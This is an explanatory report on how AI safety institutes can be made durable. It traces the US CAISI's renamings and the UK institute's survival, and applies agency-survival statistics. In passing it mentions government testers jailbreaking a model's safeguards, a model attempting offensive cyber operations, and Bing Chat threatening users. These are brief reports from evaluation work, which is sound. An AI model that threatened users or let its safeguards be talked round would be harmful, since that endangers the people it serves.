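# Speed and design quality in making AI safety institutions last

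## What does it mean to entrench an AI safety institution, and why does speed matter?

An AI safety institution is a public body that assesses what the most capable AI systems can do and works to limit their risks. The first bodies with that name were the AI Safety Institutes that the UK and the US each announced in November 2023. All such bodies have to survive elections, and people who want to found stronger ones repeatedly have to choose between setting them up quickly and taking the time to design them well.

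Suppose a legislature has the votes this session to pass an imperfect AI oversight law. The definitions are loose, nobody has worked out how many staff the regulator needs, and the enforcement chapter was written over a weekend. The sponsors could pass it now, or they could spend another two years on a better bill and risk losing the votes in an election before it is ready.

### What these bodies do, and what they rest on

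Testing is the most developed part of the work. Government researchers get access to a model, often before its release, and try to find out whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and whether its safeguards hold. In November 2024 the US institute published the results of such a test of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recounts that the testers got past the safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model answer requests it should refuse. A safety institution may also set standards for how companies test and manage risk, receive reports when something goes wrong, and enforce legal duties with fines or orders.

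Few bodies do all of this. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. The institutes ran tests, did research, wrote guidance and worked with foreign counterparts. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, regulates the AI market of the whole Union. In the US, incident reporting requirements came from the states. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted them for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

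How easily a later government can undo an AI safety institution depends first on its legal form. The weakest form is an executive order, which the next president can revoke. An office inside a department, which a minister sets up under existing powers, is a little sturdier. The US institute began this way, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with about $10 million and around a dozen staff. Brookings called the arrangement temporary and urged Congress to put the institute in statute. A statutory agency has its duties and powers set out in law, so ending it outright takes another law. An independent commission, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, also has insulation, meaning legal features that limit a president's control. These include several members, fixed terms and sometimes a rule against dismissal without cause. The stronger forms generally take more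 votes and more time to create.

### Entrenchment, reversal and hollowing out

Entrenching an institution means making it harder for later governments to undo than an ordinary decision. Lawyers sometimes use the term more narrowly. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) defines it as covering only statutes and internal rules that bind later legislative action in the same form. An ordinary AI law does not meet that definition, because the next legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote. American courts and scholars have long held that a legislature may not pass an unrepealable statute.

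Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, argue that this leaves out most entrenchment. They describe both formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules, and functional entrenchment, which works through politics. Their best example of the second is Social Security, the US pension programme, which no legal barrier protects from repeal. On the usual account, the programme created a large group of defenders who protect it. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, saying that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. An AI law that required outside audits might have a similar effect on a small scale, by creating a trade of auditors with a reason to lobby for it.

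An institution can last without being entrenched. Laws against homicide last because voters still want them, and Levinson and Sachs allow that the same may be true of Social Security. An AI regulator that outlives three changes of government may have strong legal protection, or it may have stayed popular, and anyone who wants to copy it needs to know which.

Reversal is any undoing of an institution's purpose by a later government. It comes in at least five forms:

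- Repeal, or revocation in the case of an order: President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in his first week back in office, in January 2025.
- Abolition: the US closed its Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled air fares and routes, at the end of 1984.
- Defunding: in 1995 Congress stopped paying for the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of technical advice.
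- Change of mission: in February 2025 the UK turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, with more weight on national security and crime. (The US institute lost the word "safety" that June.)
- Defeat in court: in 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the industrial codes of the National Recovery Administration, an agency two years old.

Some of these cases are clearer than others. Brookings welcomed the British institute's new name as a better description of its actual work, so whether a change of mission is a reversal depends on what one thinks the mission was. A defeat in court also differs from reversal by a later government, though a later government can cause one by declining to defend the law.

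Reversal can also happen through hollowing out, which leaves a body legally intact but without the staff, money, leadership or will to do its job. The Office of Technology Assessment is an extreme case because it closed even though Congress never repealed the law behind it. More often, a president leaves the director's post empty, the budget stays flat while the workload doubles, the good engineers go to industry, and nobody opens an enforcement case. None of this requires a vote in the legislature. AI bodies are probably more exposed to hollowing out than most, because much of their value lies in a few dozen specialists whom AI companies would like to hire.

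### The case for speed

Reforms need a policy window, a limited period in which attention and votes make them possible, and windows can be very short. On 15 September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The next day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the November elections as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, who had his own narrow bill for a company-controlled "kill switch", told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the short session after them. Within two weeks, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators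 could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections. In October, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was still arguing for rules now, before something "horrifying" happens, in an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

The same autumn also offers some support for waiting. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious texts, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rated above anything before them. Opportunities to act do return, but nobody controls when, and the wait can be long. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recalls that the summit series that began in Britain in November 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit" by early 2025, where the US vice president announced that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

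Delay also gives opponents time to organize. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes the opposition that remained after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models. The critics had mostly kept opposing the bill even when its sponsors made concessions, and next time they would already know each other and know which attacks worked. On this view, a sponsor should act while opponents are still organizing.

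Speed also matters because of how fast the technology moves. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that earlier transformative technologies took decades to get from breakthrough to wide use, while AI capabilities advance in months. Governments need a long time to build the ability to govern AI, because they have to recruit experts and set up secure ways to receive information. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will still be hiring when it needs to act. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that when an AI system connected to critical infrastructure fails, the damage can spread to other systems, so the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early safeguards often just adds up. In a hypothetical case where a hazard doubles every six months, a two-year delay makes it sixteen times larger, whereas two years of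 a testing rule impose only twice the burden of one. This argument holds only where systems are tightly connected and a mistaken early rule stays easy to remove, which entrenchment may prevent.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the better evidence sceptics usually want to wait for will not arrive by itself. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched the product and never published a report on the causes. Without an institution that can demand such reports, little evidence accumulates, and people then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to create the institution. A clean record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues also note that a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 asked for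 "reasonably positive evidence" before any action, and that other industries later made the same request about acid rain and the ozone layer. This history shows that people can abuse the call for more evidence, but it doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong. The stronger objection to waiting seems to be that an institution is needed to collect the evidence.

Finally, an institution can grow stronger once it exists. Whatever politics protected Social Security could begin only after the program was created. By October 2024, the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. Leicht, who is critical of much early AI regulation, credits the safety institutes with building expertise that many sides respected, and says they met far less resistance at their founding than binding rules did.

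### The case for care

A rule can be no better than what its drafters know. Casper and colleagues quote opponents of their argument, including Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who hold that "highly committal" policy should address only risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing computer systems, before they take a new approach. Entrenching a law is about as committal as policy gets, so this objection is stronger against entrenching a rule than against passing one.

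Facts about AI also go out of date fast. GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $100 million to train. In December 2024, Brookings notes, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a model comparable to the later GPT-4o whose final training run had cost $5.6 million. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the cost of a final run excludes earlier experiments. Still, a law that used a training cost of $100 million to decide which models to regulate would have been outdated within two years.

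Errors in an entrenched law tend to stay. Levinson and Sachs list this among the standard objections to entrenchment, along with the democratic objection that past generations should not rule the living. The mechanism that protects the law's good parts also protects its errors. Firms that have paid to comply with a clumsy rule may want their rivals to bear the same expense, and consultants who make a living from the rule will defend it too.

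A law that fails in public can also discredit the cause behind it. Leicht argues that safety rules aimed at future dangers impose burdens such as paperwork on companies now, while the benefit is a disaster that does not happen later. To win support anyway, advocates describe the dangers vividly. Some emphasized AI-designed pathogens and lost credibility when evidence then suggested that the current risk was limited. Leicht concludes that advocates should have used the first window of opportunity to found institutes, fund them and codify them in statute, but concedes that the argument is weaker if dangers arrive in sudden jumps with no warning.

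Events since December 2024 have given that thesis mixed support. California has enacted a frontier AI law, so the opposition left by SB 1047 did not block legislation there for long. But the federal executive order that Leicht thought was at risk was revoked within two months. Moving carefully can still include preparation. Whittlestone suggests drafting blueprints now for rules that no government would currently pass, so that they are ready when interest returns.

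### Why knowledge and ease of change pull apart

Both camps are describing a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and still be able to change the technology. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his argument that early on, too little is known about the consequences to justify control, but by the time they are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The 2025 position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* quotes a shorter version: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

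Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could still have changed how cars worked and how they were used, but nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. Decades later the harm was clear, but too much else depended on the car to change it easily. Using a technology teaches people about its effects but also makes it harder to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses a political reason for this difficulty, which is that constituencies form around a technology and defend it. AI also raises the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

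The dilemma is real but can sometimes be overcome. Civil aviation and nuclear power both looked like hard cases, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts them as successes because engineers could build precaution into a limited number of well-run systems. It lists technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases, and that description sounds a lot like general-purpose AI.

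Collingridge's own remedy was corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate how much of it to pay for in the early days of a technology, when it matters most. When time is short, a less flexible path can be just as reasonable.

The dilemma also applies to the oversight body itself. In the body's first year, a legislature can easily redesign it but has no record of its performance to go on. Ten years later the flaws are plain, but they are harder to fix because staff, regulated firms and allied groups have all adapted to them. Entrenchment deliberately makes changes harder still, since a process that lets supporters fix the body easily often lets opponents gut it too.

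### Speed, quality and entrenchment

Speed of enactment, quality of design and strength of entrenchment are separate properties, though arguments about timing often treat a quick law as flimsy and a slow one as solid. A statute that passed in three weeks takes the same majority to repeal as one that took three years. An executive order can be revoked within a day however well it is drafted, while a statute can last for decades despite bad drafting.

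Speed and entrenchment affect each other. A long negotiation may win over the opposition party, which would protect the law after an election, but it may also load the bill with concessions. The EU began designing its AI law in 2021 and enacted it in 2024. The slow process produced a law that was hard to repeal, but in December 2024 Leicht found it very unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI. The British government moved faster. It announced a taskforce in April 2023, renamed it in September and had announced its AI Safety Institute by November. It did this without waiting for an act of Parliament, which left the institute only weakly entrenched in law.

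## What happened to AI safety bodies created by executive action?

The American and British institutes both began without a statute and have outlasted the governments that founded them. The British one still has money and influence. The American one spent much of 2026 without a permanent head and with roughly its original budget.

### The order and the office

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later. The order and the institute had different legal bases, and that difference determined what survived.

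The order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training run, the protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry. The order did not mention the institute by name. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The institute got access to models through voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024.

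President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it. The institute stayed open because Commerce had created it under its own powers. It did not take part in the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but that month it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

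In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change a few days later, in June, the name had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), without the word "safety". The center remained part of NIST, which described it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, credited the survival of the institute's core mission to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public.

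In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the new administration told CAISI to study Chinese models, including whether they repeated Communist Party talking points. CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September and another in May 2026. MeriTalk reported that the White House also gave CAISI the lead on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A year after the revocation, someone could reasonably have said that the institute had lost little more than the word "safety" in its name.

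### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), relaying The Hill, attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) cites a source who says the instruction to remove it came while the White House was still working out its next AI order.

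Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), never mentions CAISI. The main work on advanced models goes to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 60 days they had to do two things:

- Build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.
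- Design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The three agencies must consult several officials on this work, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The NSA's director must consult CISA and two White House officials about which models qualify, but is not required to consult Commerce. A separate section directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. PYMNTS notes that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle. Nothing in the order may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

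Unlike Order 14110, Order 14409 places no compulsory duty on developers. It does set up early government access to models, as the older institute did, but it gives the lead to security agencies and keeps the results classified. CAISI's mission statement now limits its leading role to "unclassified evaluations".

CAISI did get some part in carrying out this order. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described it as having a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

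### A bad summer

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. On 20 July Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned as head of CAISI after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while still running NIST.

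There was another name change to come. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, presumably for that reason. (A bill to put the office in statute would rename it yet again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which brings back the old initials.)

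In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, described the new reporting line as informal. Critics quoted in the story worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

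### Losses and survivals

The clearest loss is the reporting duty, because nothing has replaced it. Access to models now depends on developers' goodwill. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later president could try to use it to restore the duty by executive order, but a successor could revoke that order too.

The mission has narrowed, though less than the changes of name suggest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priority risks, which a safety institute would test for anyway. The newer duties are more political. CAISI must assess foreign competitors' systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

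It is harder to establish how much the office has stopped publishing. ABC News's statement that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI also published an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, released only in mid-June. In early December, NIST was inviting comments on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. Both model assessments concern Chinese systems, however, and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026), in a letter to Lutnick, cited reports that recent assessments no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had asked for that coverage.

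Staff losses have been worst at the top. ABC News mentions departures but gives no number. However, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, found that testing and research were continuing, and credited CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI.

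The testing and research agreements lasted too. The best example is Scale's, which continued through both of the body's name changes and three changes of leadership. Its first product, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered around 67% of the questions correctly. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway. The agreement produced this real safety research in a year when the body had already lost two directors.

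The office looks most hollowed out in its funding. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about what the institute had at its founding, although by then there were more models and the office had more duties. Transformer puts the year's actual funding at about $15 million, because the office also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

### Why did the British institute keep its capacity?

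The UK's AI Security Institute has no more legal protection than CAISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and still has no regulatory powers and no statute, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. It has also been through a change of ruling party. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour, which took office in July 2024, renamed it in February 2025.

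Yet ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would make that budget around $80 million. Transformer, which counts CAISI's loan money, reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

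Early funding is part of the explanation. The institute received about £100 million while ministers were still enthusiastic, so it could hire researchers and had work to show by the time enthusiasm faded. It is also well connected inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. A minister who wanted to cut the institute would have to explain the decision to colleagues who use it.

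The politics were also much easier in Britain. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, so the incoming party wanted more AI oversight than the outgoing one. In Washington, the incoming president had campaigned on revoking his predecessor's order. The British institute has therefore survived a change of government, but it has not faced the harder test of a government hostile to it. Such a government could do what the White House did to CAISI, and probably faster, since a British government normally controls the budget as well.

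The two institutes also belong to a network that nine governments and the EU launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It too has dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members share methods, and it has published a list of key practices and open questions on measuring AI systems. It has no power over companies or its members.

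### What an executive can and cannot set up alone

These are national bodies that test frontier models. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, November 2026) studied a quite different kind of AI policy, the rules for a US state's own use of AI, and found a similar split between what came quickly and what did not. The study drew on 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state on AI.

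North Carolina's governor signed an executive order in September 2025 that told every cabinet agency to set up an AI oversight team and had officials compile high-risk uses of AI for public review. A state policy from the month before already required inventories of AI systems. It also told agencies to notify people whom an AI system might affect, but it created no enforceable right, so a person who should have been notified and wasn't has no recourse under the policy.

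Only the legislature could create rights that people can enforce. As one council member put it, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Two bills have stalled there, though legislators have not voted down either. One, which would let victims of deepfakes sue, passed two House committees in the spring of 2025 and is still in a third. The other, which would make developers report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, has been in a Senate committee since the day after it was filed in March 2025.

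Gaikwad and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how hard each measure is to carry out. An inventory fits into an existing office, while a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. An order to the governor's own agencies also faces fewer court challenges than a statute that binds outsiders. They also raise a risk, which they present as something to test rather than a finding, that legislators may see the inventories and the published plan, conclude that somebody has dealt with AI, and never enact the rights. Supporters of a quick, weak AI safety institute should take that risk seriously.

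Gaikwad and colleagues then compare policy instruments by speed and durability. A requirement that US federal agencies keep inventories of the AI they use, in place since December 2020, has lasted through two changes of administration. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people, let them opt out, and give them human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement dropped notice and opt-out. From cases like these, they conclude that executive measures that let a government see its own AI are fast and lasting, executive protections for individuals are fast but easy to revoke, and statutory protections are slow but durable.

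The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The bill was still in committee two and a half years later, when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it lapsed. Meanwhile, the government had launched a Canadian AI safety institute in November 2024 through executive action, without needing legislation. Canadians affected by a federal agency's automated decision still have some recourse, but it rests on a directive that the executive can amend.

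The three-way comparison may be too simple. The 2025 federal memorandum kept appeal and human oversight, so the executive protections were only partly revoked. Statutes have changed too. The EU has postponed its duties for many high-risk systems until December 2027, and Colorado replaced its AI act in May 2026. Statutes look durable in this comparison mostly because they are few and recent.

The evidence from North Carolina is also limited. Thirty-one of the study's 49 documents come from that state, and the other 18 states have one report each, which is too little to show how their rules developed. All nine interviewees sat on the same council. The study's cutoff was September 2026, before many of the state's deadlines. Gaikwad and colleagues expect the pattern only where an executive can act alone and binding rights require a legislature.

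Executive Order 14110 fits that pattern. Its reporting duty did bind outsiders, because Biden based it on an old statute, but the duty ended the day the presidency changed hands.

### Useful to both parties, or too weak to bother with?

The institutes may have survived because both parties had a use for them, and there is a fair amount of evidence for this in the US. In a U.S. Senate letter on CAISI (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised the office for exposing security flaws in Chinese models and asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. Khanna, a Democrat, complained that it had no permanent leader. A House committee voted unanimously in June to put the office in statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI asked for more money for it. They do not all want the same thing from CAISI,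 but each would lose something if it closed.

The less flattering explanation for CAISI's survival is that it had no power to compel anyone. This also fits the evidence, since the one compulsory part of the 2023 arrangements was the first to go, while the voluntary parts continued. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days before the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, and according to Transformer, its work had little effect on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president shaped the decision.

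But weakness does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the White House did not simply neglect CAISI. It removed a director after four days, reportedly stopped some of the office's reports, and made plans to bring three of its senior officials under closer control. CAISI had no legal power, but a published finding from a trusted government tester can embarrass a company or an administration. That influence depends on independent leadership and freedom to publish, both of which came under pressure. The British case also counts against the weakness explanation, since a government does not spend about $80 million a year on a body merely because it is harmless.

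The budget is a problem for the first reading. If both parties valued CAISI so much, it is odd that its appropriation was the same after three years of support as at the start. Support seems to have been widespread but weak. It made closing the office unattractive but did not stop the White House from taking control of it.

These bodies most plausibly survived for both reasons. They were useful, so governments had a reason to keep them, and they lacked legal power, so a government that disliked what one of them was doing could steer it instead of abolishing it. Three years is also a short time in which to judge whether they will last, since US agencies founded by executive action have tended not to survive as long as those founded by statute. In August, a group of senators argued in a U.S. Senate letter on model access (2026) that evaluating frontier models properly "requires a statutory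 framework". If Congress provides one and gives CAISI power over companies, the office would be harder to abolish, but its opponents would have a much stronger reason to try.

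## What makes government agencies last?

Many people who want CAISI to last want Congress to write it into law. Political scientists can estimate how much this helps, because the US has founded and closed hundreds of agencies since the Second World War and the government publishes a list of them. The estimates are rough, but they are probably the best available evidence on how much less durable agencies are when their founders use executive action instead.

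### Why agencies once looked immortal

Scholars long believed that government agencies almost never die. Much of the evidence came from *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), in which the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that about 85% of the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's sample missed agencies created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, because Kaufman had data only for those two years. The short-lived National Recovery Administration, for example, could not have appeared in either list. Leaving out such agencies overstates how long agencies last. Kaufman also excluded agencies outside the departments, which may be more fragile.

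Lewis avoided the problem by starting from births. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of agencies that have ended, to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997. There were 426, and 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. (The article calls this 62%, but the division gives 59%, which is the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.)

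### How elections end agencies

Agency termination here means the end of an agency in its original form, even if its tasks move elsewhere. Lewis's main finding was that political turnover raises the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency still in existence ends within the next year. The hazard was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded. It was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, because an agency's defenders then controlled no branch from which they could block its closure. A new majority in the House made little difference by itself.

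Agencies were most at risk when one party controlled everything at their founding and the other party controlled everything later. Lewis adds up the separate effects and reports a 236% increase in the hazard, but effects in this kind of model multiply, so his coefficients imply a hazard nearly five times as high.

One of his examples looks similar to CAISI's trouble over publishing. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts, and its survey of a Mississippi community had angered Southern conservatives by touching on race. When Eisenhower took office in 1953, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its work to two other agencies.

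CAISI's history includes two of the risk factors. It began under a divided government, and from January 2025 it faced a president from the other party, which also controlled Congress. In the simpler of Lewis's two models, those changes together more than triple the hazard. CAISI's survival is mildly encouraging, but an agency can survive most years even with a tripled hazard.

### How much each design feature adds

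Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, returned to nearly the same data to ask whether insulated agencies last longer. Of the 423 agencies in this version, 250 had ended by the end of 1997. The median duration was ten years, which somewhat understates full lifetimes because Lewis could follow surviving agencies only until 1997.

He modelled the natural logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the typical lifetime by *e* to the power *b*. A positive coefficient therefore means a longer lifetime.

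| Feature of the agency | Coefficient | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 0.43 (weakly significant) | 1.5 |
| Party balance among its leaders | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Regulatory function | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| Governed by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |

Other things equal, agencies created by statute last about 1.6 times as long as those created by executive action, probably because ending a statutory agency usually requires another law.

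The fixed-term result is much less certain, and its margin of error includes no effect. Fixed terms keep a president from replacing an agency's leaders immediately, but the terms eventually end. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments.

A party-balance rule limits how many of an agency's leaders may belong to one party. It has a large coefficient, but only 23 of the agencies had such a rule. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to about 9.

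Regulators lasted about two and a half times as long as agencies without regulatory functions. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI institutes survived because they had no power over anyone, since regulators should then have closed sooner. But Congress may give regulatory powers mainly to agencies that already have strong support, which could explain why regulators lasted longer.

Taken alone, having a commission in charge halved an agency's typical life, even though people tend to think of the independent commission as the sturdiest form of agency. Lewis suggests that commissions have a reputation for being slow and bad at planning, which makes them easier targets. The durable commissions were protected by rules that often came with the form, such as party balance. A sponsor who gives an AI regulator five commissioners but lets the president choose and dismiss them freely has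 probably picked the worst combination.

### The survival calculation

The model also gives the chance that an agency is still alive after *t* years:

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. The typical lifetime on a logarithmic scale is μ, and the spread of lifetimes, σ, is 1.39. Each design feature raises or lowers μ by its coefficient. With every other variable at zero, μ is 2.26 for an agency created by executive action and 2.75 for one created by statute, a difference of 0.49. These figures describe a permanent agency with a single head, no regulatory function and none of the other protections.

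Take the executive agency at fifteen years. The logarithm of 15 is 2.71. Subtracting 2.26 leaves 0.45, and dividing by 1.39 gives 0.32. About 63% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the agency has a 37% chance of still existing. The same steps give the other figures:

| | Alive after 4 years | Alive after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Executive action (μ = 2.26) | 74% | 37% |
| Statute (μ = 2.75) | 84% | 51% |

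Four years is one presidential term. Over that period the statute is worth about ten percentage points, which is useful but hardly a guarantee, and three in four executive agencies get through without one. The benefit grows to about 14 points after twelve years or so and then shrinks, because eventually most agencies of both kinds have gone. (Lewis reports a gap of 20 to 30 points at fifty years from his own simulations. A coefficient of 0.49 can't produce a gap above about 14 points at any age.)

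The same formula gives a non-regulatory commission with a statute and no other protection a 32% chance of lasting fifteen years, slightly worse than the executive agency with a single head. With fixed terms and party balance as well, the chance rises to 75%. That last figure is rough because few agencies had all of these features, but it is fairly clear that writing such protections into a statute helps an agency last.

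### Why would insulation work?

Lewis argues that fixed terms and party balance help an agency survive for two reasons, even though a new majority can repeal any statute. A repeal is difficult to pass, and Congress often doesn't want one. An agency under close presidential control changes course with each president, and sooner or later one of them pushes it in a direction Congress dislikes. An insulated agency stays closer to the views of the middle of Congress, which change more slowly than presidents' views, so fewer legislators want to end it.

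Lewis has only indirect evidence of what agencies decided, because no good measure of decisions exists across hundreds of them. Fixed terms and party balance do almost nothing to make an agency harder to abolish, so if they lengthen its life anyway, they presumably do so by changing how it behaves. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on two coefficients, one weak and the other based on 23 agencies. Lewis also tested whether Republican presidents who want a smaller government target the agencies that are easiest to close, and found no support for this rival explanation.

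Insulating agencies from politics also makes them harder for a president to coordinate. As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways, so that transport would be "no political football". As president, he found transport policy scattered among bodies he could not coordinate, and he came to favour a single department under presidential control.

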